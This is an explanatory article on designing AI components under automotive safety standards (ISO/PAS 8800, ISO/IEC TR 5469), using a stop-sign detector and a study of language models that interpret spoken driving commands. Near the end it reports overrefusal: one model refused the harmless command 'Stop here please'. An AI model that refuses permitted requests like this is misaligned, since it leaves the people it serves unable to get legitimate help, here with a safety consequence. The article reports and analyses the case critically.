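# Designing the architecture and development process of AI systems under safety standards

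## What the standards ask of designers

Safety standards are published rules for products that could injure people by behaving wrongly. Engineers follow them during development, and assessors check the finished work against them. Standards bodies have recently begun to write such rules for products that contain artificial intelligence (AI), such as cars that use a neural network to find road signs in camera images. These rules leave the choice of network to designers, who must choose an architecture and a development process that can meet stated safety requirements, revise both when evidence shows a shortfall, and keep records that an assessor can check.

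For road vehicles, the most direct statement of this task is Clause 10 of ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). A technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, covers similar topics for all industries, and several other sectors have their own rules. The full text of ISO/PAS 8800 is available only for purchase, but *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) lists the main requirements and works through them for a detector that finds traffic signs in video from a self-driving car's camera.

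### Why a learned function needs different rules

Conventional safety software begins with a list of requirements. Programmers write code for each one, reviewers trace the requirement to the lines that implement it, and testers exercise those lines. If the requirement is to cut a motor's power above a certain temperature, someone can find the temperature comparison in the code and check it.

Nobody writes the lines that recognise a stop sign. An algorithm generates the model from training data, and confidence in the result then depends heavily on testing, as Joyce, Ghahremani and colleagues (2025), in *Why ISO/PAS 8800 is pivotal across all technology sectors including aerospace*, point out. The training data stand in for a specification. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, argues that this is unavoidable, because for all but the most trivial uses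 of machine learning no one can write down the correct output for every possible input. What engineers can write down is a set of constraints on behaviour. Burton frames these as a contract. Let I be the set of possible inputs, A(i) the assumptions that an input i has to satisfy, and G(i, M(i)) the guarantee that the system M must meet on that input. The system fulfils the contract if

for every i in I: A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i)).

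For the sign detector, A might cover images from an undamaged camera on the kinds of road the car is built for, and G might be that the detector finds any stop sign within 80 metres. No one can check this for every image a camera could take, so engineers run the system on a sample and measure λ, the fraction of inputs satisfying A for which G fails. They accept the system if 1 − λ exceeds an agreed threshold. The measured rate predicts the rate on the road only if the test images resemble what the car will meet, and Burton concedes that nobody can perfectly characterise the distribution of inputs for automated driving.

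A requirement in this form changes what counts as a defect. One of Hawkins's safety requirements is that the detector correctly locate stop signs on the car's path in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres. A single missed frame doesn't violate this requirement, and no faulty line of code caused the miss. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how BMW assured the safety of its first car that lets the driver look away from the road. It identifies the main difficulty with the older standard for vehicle electronics as its method of resolving every error that anyone finds. In the paper's example, a perception system must detect pedestrians within 50 metres, with a position error of at most one metre. Developers can keep improving the system, but intensive testing will always turn up cases that violate the requirement.

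For most kinds of AI, engineers cannot use inspection or formal methods to determine whether a model meets its safety requirements, according to Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) in *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*. That is a little too strong as a general statement, since Hawkins uses a formal verification tool to help establish how much haze the sign detector tolerates. But tolerance to haze is a much narrower property than the ability to find stop signs. Evidence about a model also goes out of date easily. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, observe that fine-tuning a model for a new task changes its weights, and therefore the behaviour that earlier checks had established.

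Much of the older discipline still applies, because the model runs on ordinary processors inside ordinary software, where a bad pointer or a division by zero does as much harm as ever. Burton argues that the methods for catching such errors still suit the platforms that train and execute the model, but do little about weaknesses in what the model has learned.

### The parts of the system and the ways they fail

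Skoglund and colleagues report that ISO/PAS 8800 defines an *AI system* as an element that delivers an AI-based function and contains one or more *AI components*. A component can be a trained model, or a step that processes data before or after the model. In Hawkins's example, a pre-processing step first evens out the light in the camera image, removes sensor noise, and may reject a picture that is too dark or comes from a damaged camera. A trained model then draws a box around each object and labels it, for example as a "stop sign". Together these steps make up the AI system.

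The *encompassing system* is the larger system that contains the AI system, here the car's automated driving platform. It merges the detections with information from other channels in a database of nearby objects, decides what the car should do, and operates the brakes and steering. Whether a missed sign is dangerous depends mostly on what happens outside the detector, because the encompassing system sees many frames of the same sign as the car approaches and can tolerate misses in some of them.

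A *functional insufficiency* is a limit in specification or performance that can cause unsafe behaviour although nothing has broken. Burton traces how such a limit leads to an accident. A gap in the training data or a limitation of the architecture creates a weakness in the model. Some input, the *triggering condition*, exposes the weakness, and the model gives a wrong output. If no later step compensates, the system fails. Hawkins's dataset, for example, had too few images with heavy rain. A detector trained on it might work well for weeks and then miss a sign in a downpour, even though the camera, chip and code all work correctly. Engineers can interrupt this chain early, with better data, or late, with a check on the output.

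The last term, *assurance argument*, means a structured case, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe in a stated context. It has to cover the whole chain, which is one reason a test score alone is not an assurance argument.

### How three standards divide the work

ISO/PAS 8800 adapts and extends two older standards for the safety of vehicle electronics to cover the AI system and its models. ISO 26262 covers *functional safety*, which means preventing harm from faults, either random hardware failures or systematic mistakes in hardware or software. ISO 21448 covers the *safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF), which means preventing harm from functional insufficiencies and from foreseeable misuse by drivers.

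Suppose a car drives through a stop sign. If a memory cell flipped, or a programmer made a mistake in the code that resizes images, ISO 26262 covers the cause. If nothing malfunctioned but the model missed the sign because of low sun, the cause is a functional insufficiency. Engineers then use ISO 21448 to judge at vehicle level how much of that risk is acceptable. They use ISO/PAS 8800 to turn that judgment into requirements on the AI system and to look for causes in its data and design. Hazard analysis for the whole vehicle is still covered by ISO 26262 and ISO 21448.

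The boundaries between the three documents are not always clear. ISO includes systematic errors and random hardware errors of AI elements in the scope of ISO/PAS 8800, but one of the requirements Hawkins lists refers developers to ISO 26262 for the same faults. Skoglund and colleagues place the AI system as a whole and the models inside it under ISO/PAS 8800, but leave a conventional pre-processing step under ISO 26262 even where it is part of the AI system. Some products do not need all three documents. ISO gives the example of an engine controller that uses AI to optimise performance, which falls under ISO/PAS 8800 but not ISO 21448, because ISO 21448 concerns functions that must perceive their surroundings. Skoglund and colleagues likewise needed only ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 for an AI that estimates the charge in an electric car's battery.

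ISO 26262 sorts hazards into integrity levels from A to D according to how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how well the driver could control it. Hazards that score low are labelled QM, for quality management, and have no integrity level. In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) at the chipmaker Qualcomm warn against taking QM to mean that a component cannot hurt anyone. Their example is a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads while they remain responsible for the car. Because of that responsibility, the ISO 26262 analysis rated unintended activation as QM. ISO 21448 still required an assessment of the remaining risk, because a perception component that wrongly reports a suitable road could lead the driver to let go at the wrong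 moment, causing severe injuries. They assumed that this risk was too high and did not measure it, so the case does not show how often such events happen, but it does show that a QM label does not exempt an AI component from safety work.

### What Clause 10 requires

The title of Clause 10 is "Selection of AI technologies, architectural and development measures". By the time designers reach it they have a set of *AI safety requirements*, checkable conditions that the AI system must meet so that the encompassing system is safe. Hawkins gives four objectives for the design phase:

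- to select suitable AI technologies and justify the choice;
- to identify architectural and development measures that fulfil the safety requirements before deployment;
- to identify architectural measures against remaining insufficiencies that come to light after deployment;
- to identify measures that keep the requirements fulfilled in the *target execution environment*, the hardware and software on which the finished AI runs in the product.

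Under these objectives, designers must justify that the chosen technologies and methods can meet the AI safety requirements. Popularity or a good record on some other task is not enough by itself. Designers must also allocate the requirements to components. In the sign detector, for example, they could require the pre-processing step to reject unusable images and the model to achieve a given detection rate on the rest.

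Next, designers must define "sufficient measures", both to make the components meet their requirements and to reduce the risk from the errors that components will still make. A detector that exactly meets Hawkins's 95% requirement misses one frame in twenty, and the second kind of measure deals with those misses. For instance, the decision software might act on several frames together. This works well only if the misses are scattered rather than consecutive, so Burton suggests limiting the number of successive errors as well as the average error rate. Designers must then argue that the whole combination of measures is effective.

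Designers must also carry out a *safety analysis*, a systematic search for ways the design can fail dangerously. The analysis always covers the AI system's outputs, but it covers the architectural elements inside the system only "where reasonably practicable". This concession is sensible because an analyst can list what goes wrong when the system misses a sign, reports one that isn't there or puts one in the wrong place, but can say much less about an individual layer of a neural network.

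A separate requirement covers the target execution environment. Developers usually train a model on large computers and then shrink it to fit the car's processor, after which it may behave differently from the version they tested. They have to identify such differences, evaluate the possible effect on the safety requirements, and add measures where necessary. The last requirement, which is basic practice in machine learning, is that developers train models on the training dataset and evaluate them on a separate validation dataset.

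The three resulting work products are the architecture of the AI component or system, its development process, and the implemented component. For the development process, the team has to document how it chose its data, trained candidate models and selected one, because these decisions are hard to infer from the finished weights.

The whole clause distinguishes between architectural and development measures. An *architectural measure* is a feature of the system's structure that prevents, detects or contains AI errors, such as a second sensor or a *monitor* that can block an implausible output while the car is driving. A *development measure* is a step in how people build the AI that makes errors less likely or easier to find. In Hawkins's example, developers added synthetic rain to the training images, and people outside the development team assembled the images for the final test. Development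 measures are applied before the car leaves the factory, which probably explains why the objective about insufficiencies found after deployment mentions only architectural measures. When the car meets a downpour that nobody foresaw, only what is on board can help. A different clause covers later retraining.

Annex G of ISO/PAS 8800 gives examples of both architectural and development measures. The August 2024 draft lists redundant architectures and monitoring of the environment alongside training techniques such as data augmentation and "robust learning". Some entries belong to both groups. Calibrating a model's confidence scores, so that a score of 0.8 means about an 80% chance of being right, happens during development, but much of its value comes from letting a monitor use those scores on the road. The annex is "informative", ISO's term for guidance that imposes no obligations.

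### Whether the guidance is too general

The ISO document concentrates on principles for building a project-specific assurance argument. It deliberately does not specify how much redundancy is enough or which training method to use. Its introduction explains that AI applications are too varied, and the state of the art moves too fast, for "detailed requirements on the process or product characteristics" that would reduce risk to an acceptable level.

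For the conventional side of their battery estimator, Skoglund and colleagues could use the tables in ISO 26262. These list typical sensor failures, such as a constant offset or a signal stuck at one value, and methods for testing the safeguards. For the AI model, they had to add their own considerations about whether the training data were good enough and would stay valid as conditions changed.

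Some of the people who have to apply ISO/PAS 8800 think it leaves out too much. Werling and colleagues say it presupposes that the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle has already been broken down into error rates for the AI component. They argue that neither older standard provides a way to do this for cars in which the driver may stop watching the road, because ISO 21448 "stays vague" on the method and ISO 26262 is poorly suited to components whose outputs are always uncertain. BMW built its own statistical framework to fill the gap.

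Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026), in *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, reach a similar conclusion about large language models that control vehicles. ISO/PAS 8800 has only a few short sections on *value alignment*, meaning whether an AI system acts in line with human values and intentions. Its suggestions include reward modelling, which a carmaker can seldom do on a model rented from an AI company, and value specification, which in practice tends to mean written instructions in the prompt. The researchers ran thirty spoken commands through an open-source driving system with each of four language models. Some replies arrived within a tenth of a second, while others took many seconds. One model refused a command to stop. The researchers could not complete a safety argument with the solutions that ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 offer.

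Joyce and colleagues, who work at the safety consultancy Critical Systems Labs, regard the reliance on argument as the document's main strength, because it deals with AI on its own terms instead of fitting it into a procedure meant for hand-written code. They also expect updates to arrive within months or even weeks instead of years, so any fixed list of approved techniques would soon be out of date. Hawkins's use case shows that a team can act on the guidance, since it arrives at a specific target for the detector, a mean average precision (a combined score for finding, labelling and placing signs) of at least 0.90. But the number comes from Hawkins's analysis of one vehicle, and another team would have to find and defend its own.

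The reply works better against one complaint than the other. Feakins and colleagues cannot complete their argument, which is a useful result because it shows carmakers that nobody yet has the evidence to let a language model steer. A longer list of techniques would not have created that evidence. BMW's complaint still stands, because Clause 10 requires measures sufficient to meet the AI safety requirements, and "sufficient" has no firm meaning if no one can say how those requirements follow from the risk to people on the road. A large manufacturer can hire statisticians to work this out, but a small supplier may have to accept whatever number its customer sends.

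The document is a Publicly Available Specification (the "PAS" in its name), which ISO can issue with less formal agreement than a full International Standard needs. ISO marked the 2024 edition for revision on 10 February 2026 and has since dropped a plan to replace it with another PAS in two parts. The committee registered projects for two full International Standards on 7 October 2026, and both are now in preparation. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will contain the definitions and concepts, and *Part 2* will contain the general requirements and the AI safety life cycle. Part 2 is meant to apply to every AI technology, with refinements for particular methods such as machine learning left to later parts, so designers who want more detail than Clause 10 gives will probably have to wait for those.

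## Choosing the AI's role and the kind of model

Designers have to decide what the AI will do before they compare models. A network that finds stop signs could make a car brake, light up an icon on the dashboard, or sort images for engineers building another function. The network might be the same in each case, but the harm from a missed sign would differ greatly, and so would the amount of safety work.

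*Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report (TR 5469) by ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), contains a scheme for sorting such uses. The scheme depends on *safety functions*, which bring equipment to a safe state, or keep it there, with respect to a specific hazardous event, such as the emergency stop function on a factory robot. Designers give each use of AI a *usage level*, which describes its role in relation to safety functions, and a *technology class*, which describes how far existing safety methods can deal with the technology.

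### Usage levels

The table paraphrases the six levels and applies them to a car.

| Level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works inside a safety-relevant system and can make its decisions automatically | A sign detector whose output makes the car brake |
| A2 | Works inside such a system but cannot make its decisions | A model that diagnoses a failing camera |
| B1 | Only helps to develop such a system; the resulting function can make decisions automatically | A code generator for the emergency-braking software |
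| B2 | Only helps to develop such a system; the resulting function cannot make decisions automatically | A code generator for the camera's self-test |
| C | Is not part of a safety function but can affect one indirectly | A hazard forecast that changes how often emergency braking has to act |
| D | Is not part of a safety function and cannot affect one, because designers have isolated it | A music recommender on a separate processor |

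The boundary between C and D matters most in practice, because the requirements for D are much lighter. In *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*, Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2026) describe an AI system they designed for ships that take on compressed hydrogen as fuel. If hydrogen leaks inside the ship, one model estimates the leak rate from early sensor readings, and another forecasts how the gas will spread and estimates the uncertainty of that forecast. A separate emergency shutdown, run by conventional logic, closes the valves once the gas is concentrated enough to burn. The AI's output does not affect that logic, so the designers assigned the AI to level D.

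Level C looks like a better fit. ISO/IEC's example of level C is an AI technique that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system. The forecast is meant to let operators act early enough to avoid triggering the shutdown, so a good forecast would lower that rate, while a falsely reassuring one could raise it. The shutdown would be equally independent at either level, but at level C the forecaster would probably need its own safety requirements, and it could not keep learning in service as it could at level D.

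### Technology classes

Engineers can develop and review Class I technology with existing functional safety standards. For Class II, those standards provide only part of the necessary risk reduction, but engineers can identify additional methods that achieve the rest. For Class III, no known set of methods is sufficient. The full scheme also appears in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), an identical national edition.

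Level and class together roughly indicate risk. At levels A1 to C, existing standards suffice for Class I, Class II needs "an appropriate set of requirements" on top of them, and Class III has no accepted route. At level D the class makes no difference, because the safety work goes into keeping the AI separate. Risk is therefore highest for a Class III model at level A1, but ISO and IEC attach no numbers to it. A designer can learn from the scheme that a Class III model should not control the brakes, but not how much more evidence a Class II model needs at A1 than at C, because the entry for Class II is the same at both levels.

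Existing standards may also restrict Class I more than the scheme suggests. IEC 61508 is the IEC's functional safety standard for all industries. According to *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022), its software part advises against AI at safety integrity level 2 or above, on a scale that runs to 4, because AI can make software harder to understand, predict, test and check against its specification. An assessor who follows IEC 61508 might therefore object even to a simple model in Class I. TR 5469 cannot overrule that objection because it contains no requirements, but according to Ladkin's *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (2024), courts tend to treat such documents as evidence of how the profession thinks things should be done.

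### Three models compared

Suppose a small model decides whether a camera picture is too dark for the sign detector. It multiplies brightness, contrast and exposure time each by a weight, adds the results, and compares the sum with a threshold. If engineers set the weights by hand, reviewers can assess the knowledge behind them in the usual way, so the model belongs in Class I. It can also belong there if an algorithm learned the weights, provided that engineers analyse and verify them afterwards. Ladkin similarly thinks standard verification can be applied to most software based on symbolic AI, which uses explicit logical rules. The model only checks pictures, so its usage level is probably A2.

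The type of model does not determine the class by itself. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition warns that decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, quickly become too complex to understand in real applications, despite their reputation for being easy to inspect.

The stop-sign detector is at level A1 if the car brakes without human approval. Engineers cannot work out from its weights which signs it will miss, but it still fits Class II because its task is narrow and has clear right answers. They can specify which roads and weather it must handle, collect labelled pictures of them, and count the misses. Each part of the software has its own class, so the library that does the detector's arithmetic can be in Class I while the trained network is in Class II.

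A large language model that turns a passenger's words into driving commands is also at level A1. Its input is anything a passenger might say, and nobody has a complete list of the right responses. Since Feakins and colleagues could not complete a safety argument for such a controller, Class III is the cautious choice. The same model drops to level B if it only drafts test scenarios for engineers to review, and to level D if it runs on an isolated processor and only recommends restaurants. Changing the model's role is often more practical than trying to improve the model until it qualifies for the original role.

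### Deriving acceptance criteria in three stages

For a Class II model, designers have to work out the "appropriate set of requirements" themselves. TR 5469 gives them a method, the *three-stage realization principle*, which divides building and running an AI system into data acquisition, knowledge induction, and the processing that generates outputs. Knowledge induction includes both training and whatever human experts contribute. The stages are meant to make designers consider the data as well as the software, not to serve as a project schedule.

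At each stage designers begin with desirable properties, turn them into specific topics, choose methods that address those topics, and derive acceptance criteria from the methods. For the sign detector, the work might go like this:

- **Data acquisition.** The images should represent the weather that the car will meet. The topic is heavy rain, the method is to count the images by rainfall, and the criterion is a minimum number taken in heavy rain.
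- **Knowledge induction.** The model should be robust to rain. Developers test it on rainy images that they kept out of training, and the criterion is a maximum rate of missed signs.
- **Processing and outputs.** Detections should arrive in time to be useful. Developers time the model on the car's own processor, and the criterion is a maximum delay.

An overall argument must then show that these criteria agree with a general rule for acceptable risk. One such rule, ALARP, requires risk to be as low as reasonably practicable. Another, GAMAB, requires a new system to be at least as good overall as what it replaces.

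Designers also have to choose the scale at which to measure performance. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022), a set of slides about a late draft of the technical report, lists measures for single pixels, whole images, sequences of images and entire datasets. A detector that finds 97% of signs across a dataset may still miss one faded sign the whole time the car is approaching it, and a measure for sequences would show this.

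The method helps designers ask the right questions but doesn't supply the thresholds. Flehmig and colleagues call the technical report an initial guide with gaps where it gives no recommendations. Its planned follow-up, ISO/IEC TS 22440, was still a committee draft when they wrote in October 2026.

Ladkin's more basic objection is that the underlying picture of AI, as a simple path from data to a prediction, does not fit adaptive controllers. After an airliner lost all its aerodynamic controls in 1989, NASA built an experimental aircraft that pilots could fly by engine thrust alone. A neural network translated their normal commands into thrust settings and kept adapting during flight. The network's outputs moved the aircraft, which changed the network's next inputs.

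Part of this objection no longer applies. Ladkin quotes a passage that describes AI as a model that stores knowledge and a conventional algorithm that queries it, whereas the published text describes a model and its parameters. But the diagram of the three stages leaves out feedback loops, according to a note in the published text. The scheme also restricts levels A to C to AI that has finished learning before release, which excludes NASA's controller. The sign detector avoids both problems because it only reports its detections and its weights stay fixed.

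### Justifying the choice

Clause 10 of ISO/PAS 8800 requires designers to justify the technology they choose, and they can sensibly begin with whether they need machine learning at all. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), a set of recommendations from a German project on auditing AI, proposes that a safety argument first show that developers have avoided data-driven models as far as reasonably practicable. To show this, they would have to argue that conventional safety software could hardly do the same job. This is easy to argue for the sign detector, because nobody knows how to write rules that reliably recognise a stop sign half hidden by a branch at dusk. It is much harder to argue for the check on dark pictures, where a fixed brightness limit might work as well as a learned formula.

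The same test applies to AI that only helps engineers. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) requires the team to check whether an established deterministic tool (one that always gives the same output for the same input) already produces the result and has evidence of its validity within stated limits. If so, the team has to document what AI would add in capability, efficiency or cost.

When machine learning is necessary, designers need evidence that the kind of model they choose can meet the requirement. Hawkins's requirement concerns stop signs within 80 metres on the car's path, so results on frames with such signs are better evidence than a high rank on a public benchmark of street photographs.

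The justification should also cover known weaknesses. Ladkin cites research in which the order of training examples changed the decisions of some neural networks. Other research suggests that training can leave a network's behaviour *underspecified*, meaning that several versions score equally well in testing but behave differently in use. A team that trains each candidate network only once could mistake a lucky run for a good design, so it should train each one several times and compare the results.

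Designers must also consider how thoroughly people can test and understand the model. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition says that models that are easier to explain sometimes make worse decisions. It recommends documenting an evaluation of interpretability even when the model can't be fully explained, because this helps in comparing candidates and investigating accidents. Suppose a model must find 95% of signs. An inspectable model that finds 93% fails this requirement, while an opaque one that finds 97% meets it. If both met it, the inspectable model would have an advantage, because engineers could look for dangerous cases that the test images left out.

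Finally, the answer has to come in time. A car at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres per second, so it reaches a sign 80 metres away in less than six seconds, and braking takes part of that time. The relevant delay is the longest plausible one, measured from the sensor to the command. Tests of language models in a driving system show that the average delay of the model alone can be misleading.

### General-purpose models from outside suppliers

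Much of this justification assumes that the designers also train the model. A carmaker that rents a language model from an AI company has no say over its training data, training method or original purpose. Feakins and colleagues say that the general-purpose model must then be assured twice, first "upstream", where the AI company builds it, and again "downstream", in the particular vehicle.

In terms of the three-stage principle, the AI company carries out data acquisition and most of knowledge induction, and the carmaker can set and check criteria mainly for the outputs. This makes it hard to meet Clause 10, which calls for records of how the team chose its data and trained the model. The carmaker cannot write those records, and the AI company may not disclose enough to replace them.

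Carmakers can still select the model, evaluate it for the intended use, and add safeguards around it. Written instructions in the prompt are a weak safeguard because they rely on the model to follow them. Fine-tuning gives more control but can have unintended consequences. Feakins and colleagues cite research from 2023 in which this happened after further training on seemingly harmless data, such as mathematical symbols. Open-weight models, which a carmaker can download and run itself, solve only part of the problem because developers still have limited ability to make targeted changes to them.

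The researchers tested spoken commands on Talk2Drive, a driving system. Speech-recognition software transcribes the driver's words, a language model interprets them, and the system runs a matching script that would operate the vehicle. The four models tested were GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-5.2 from OpenAI, Gemini 3 Flash Preview from Google, and Claude Opus 4.5 from Anthropic. Ten of the 30 commands concerned a highway, ten an intersection and ten a car park. A person spoke every command live into a laptop microphone, and the models had no memory of earlier runs. The researchers recorded the delays and compared each model's choice of script with that of a simple keyword-matching rule.

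| Model | Mean delay, speech to command | Longest delay | Agreement with keyword rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8 s | 4.6 s | 17 of 30 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.1 s | 4.5 s | 21 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.7 s | 5.2 s | 18 of 30 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 17.5 s (language model only) | 105.1 s | 19 of 30 |

At 50 km/h, a car would travel about 25 metres during GPT-3.5 Turbo's mean delay and nearly 1.5 kilometres during Gemini's longest one. The researchers conclude that models which reason at length before answering are unsuitable for vehicles. The results do rule out the configuration they measured, but the conclusion is broad, since they tested only one such model in one configuration and abandoned a second because it was so slow.

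The agreement figures are harder to interpret, because the keyword rule was often a poor guide. When the driver said "Please speed up", the rule and all four models selected a change to the left lane, so each model scored a match for a questionable manoeuvre. When the driver called the vehicle in front "weird", the rule and three of the models selected a change to the right lane. GPT-5.2 adjusted the speed instead, which may well have been wiser but counted as a mismatch. The researchers warn against treating the figures as measures of correctness.

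Some errors began before the language model received any input. The request to slow down and move to the right lane reached Claude as an empty transcript, and the system changed to the left lane. In another run, the speech software turned an English request about leaving a car park into Welsh. The speaker repeated the commands for each model, so the transcripts differed between runs and the test cannot cleanly separate a model's mistakes from those of the speech software. A carmaker would have to justify the whole chain in any case, and a system that changes lanes in response to an empty message is unsafe whichever model it uses.

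The model that refused to stop was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which answered "Stop here please" by saying that it could not assist with the request. The researchers attribute this to *overrefusal*, a model's tendency to refuse harmless requests, which arises earlier, when the AI company trains the model. Such a reply is an annoyance in a chat window, but here it left the driver unable to stop the car by voice.

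Newer models have superseded all four, so these delays and scores cannot show how a current model would perform. The researchers did not set out to measure how often such failures happen, and 30 commands would be too few to establish it. The findings still bear on how a carmaker should select a model, because no single score would have identified a safe choice. The fastest model on average was the one that refused to stop, and the model that agreed most often with the keyword rule took over a second longer on average. A supplier's next version may respond faster but refuse different requests, so the carmaker has to repeat the tests whenever the model changes.

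Despite its faults, the keyword rule handled "Stop here please" correctly. A designer could have a fixed rule like this act on "stop" before the request reaches the language model, and use the model to interpret remarks that don't need immediate action.

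## Turning vehicle safety targets into requirements for each component

Once designers have chosen a kind of model, they have to work out how well it must perform. Hazard analysis concerns how often the whole car may endanger someone, but engineers test a sign detector on single images. Clause 9 of ISO/PAS 8800 covers how to turn safety targets for the vehicle into requirements for its AI components. According to Hawkins, designers must trace each AI safety requirement to its source, such as a safety requirement on the AI system or a possible cause of a functional insufficiency. They must also justify why the requirements are a reasonable way to make the system safe.

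### From missed signs to three system requirements

In Hawkins's example, the sign detector passes its labelled boxes to an object database, which tracks each object and estimates its position. The labels cover the sign types in the *operational design domain* (ODD), the conditions in which the car is designed to operate. A detector error can leave a sign out of the database, add one that doesn't exist or put one in the wrong place. Hawkins writes a requirement for each case.

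The vehicle safety analysis first sets how many stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles. Hawkins gives no figure, but if the limit is 0.1, the car may miss one sign every 10,000 miles. If it encounters 200 stop signs per 1,000 miles, it may miss one in 2,000.

The car sees each sign in many frames, so the system architect specifies how many detections the decision software needs before it acts. These detections must come early enough for the car to stop comfortably, even at its highest speed and on a bad road surface. The table shows how many frames are usable if the detector can detect signs from 80 metres away, the camera takes 10 frames a second, and the car brakes at 3 m/s². The figures exclude processing delays.

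| Speed | Braking distance | Distance left for detection | Usable frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 32 m | 48 m | 34 |
| 60 km/h | 46 m | 34 m | 20 |
| 70 km/h | 63 m | 17 m | 8 |
| 80 km/h | 82 m | none | 0 |

A range of 80 metres is therefore adequate only up to a certain speed. On faster roads, designers would need to extend the detector's range, make the car brake harder or lower its maximum speed.

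Hawkins arrives at three requirements:

- **Missed signs.** The detector must correctly locate stop signs on the car's path in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres.
- **False detections.** When there is no stop sign at a location on the path, the detector must report none with a probability above 99% per frame.
- **Position.** The system must place stop signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

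A false detection may make a car stop for no reason, and the car may then be hit from behind or provoke other drivers into sudden overtaking. Position also matters because some signs apply only to certain lanes. A car that misplaces a sign meant for vehicles leaving the motorway might brake on the main carriageway.

In its original wording, the second requirement is that the model "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". Read literally, this could permit false detections in up to 99% of frames. Hawkins surely means a false-detection rate below 1%, but the wording should be unambiguous so that the requirement can be checked.

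### What the percentages allow

Suppose the detector finds 99 out of every 100 stop signs in 96% of frames but never finds the other one, perhaps because it is faded. Its overall detection rate is 0.99 × 0.96 = 95.04%, so it meets the first requirement. But the car would miss two signs per 1,000 miles, 20 times the number assumed above.

The per-frame error rate alone isn't enough to estimate how often the car will miss a whole sign, because misses are seldom independent. A branch that hides a sign in one frame usually still hides it in the next. If misses were independent, a detector that misses 5% of frames would miss ten in a row with a probability of 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion, and the same requirement would be more than strict enough.

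Designers can close this gap with a separate requirement measured per sign. For example, the system might have to detect 1,999 of every 2,000 signs in at least five frames before the car reaches its braking point. To be 95% confident of that rate, testers would need about 6,000 different signs without a miss, counting all frames of the same sign as one test.

The limit on false detections has a similar problem. At 10 frames a second, a 1% error rate produces 360 false detections an hour. If the software waits for three detections in a row and the errors are independent, this falls to roughly one every 28 hours. But the model may mistake an advertising board for a stop sign in every frame, in which case waiting doesn't help. Hawkins suggests that the system could also use the car's GPS location to estimate whether a stop sign is likely there. Waiting for more frames also has a drawback, because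 the table gives only eight usable frames for a car at 70 km/h.

### Why one average score needs its own justification

Hawkins next turns the three system requirements into two that developers can use to build and test the model. The model must achieve a *mean average precision* (mAP) of at least 0.90 for stop signs, and it must maintain this score across a list of weather, lighting and sign conditions.

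The score depends on how well the model's box matches the true box around a sign. Engineers measure this with *intersection over union* (IoU):

IoU = area that both boxes share ÷ total area that the two boxes cover.

Identical boxes have an intersection over union (IoU) of 1, and boxes that do not overlap have an IoU of 0. A box that is the right size but is shifted sideways by a third of its width scores 0.5. A detection counts as correct if it has the right label and its IoU exceeds a chosen limit, often 0.5.

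*Precision* is the fraction of reported signs that are correct, and *recall* is the fraction of real signs that the model finds. The model gives each detection a confidence score, and engineers choose a cut-off below which the software ignores it. Lowering the cut-off raises recall but usually lets in more false detections. *Average precision* is the area under the curve of precision p against recall r:

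AP = ∫₀¹ p(r) dr.

The mAP is the mean of this area over the types of sign, and in some versions also over several IoU limits.

Mean average precision (mAP) combines missed signs, false detections and box placement into one score, so a good result on one can hide a bad result on another. A model that finds 90% of the stop signs in the test frames with no false detections, and never finds the other 10%, has an average precision of exactly 0.90 for stop signs. It would meet a target of 0.90 but couldn't reach a 95% detection rate at any confidence cut-off.

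The score also depends on how common stop signs are in the test data. Suppose a model finds 96% of signs and reports a false one in 1% of empty frames. If half of 10,000 test frames contain a stop sign, the model makes 4,800 correct detections and 50 false ones, a precision of 99%. On a road where only one frame in 200 contains a stop sign, the same model would make 48 correct detections and about 100 false ones in 10,000 frames, a precision of about a third.

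Box overlap is also a poor measure of distance error. Suppose the software uses a sign's apparent size to estimate its distance. A box that is 11% too narrow and 11% too short still has an IoU of about 0.8, but makes the sign seem 12% farther away. For a sign 10 metres away, the error is just over 1.2 metres, which breaks the position requirement. For a sign 80 metres away, it is nearly 10 metres.

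Hawkins recognises that developers must justify the 0.90 threshold. It asks them to calculate distances from the video images and show that an overlap poor enough to violate the mAP requirement also violates the 1.2-metre limit. This would show that the threshold is not needlessly strict, but for safety developers need to show the converse, that any position error above 1.2 metres also fails the overlap test. A simpler solution is to test the three system requirements directly, at the cut-off the car will use, and keep mAP for comparing candidate models.

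### Requirements for each set of conditions

The second model requirement covers four levels of rain, four of fog, four settings for glare, three levels of ambient light, three degrees of obscuration and three degrees of damage to the sign. These form 1,728 combinations, some of which will never occur. Hawkins requires the model to achieve the score "over" these ranges, but does not specify whether it must do so in each combination or on average.

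An average detection rate would be a weak requirement. If heavy rain affects 2% of frames, a model that finds signs in 96% of the other frames and only 50% of the rainy ones averages just over 95%. But someone driving through an hour of heavy rain would have a 50% detection rate throughout.

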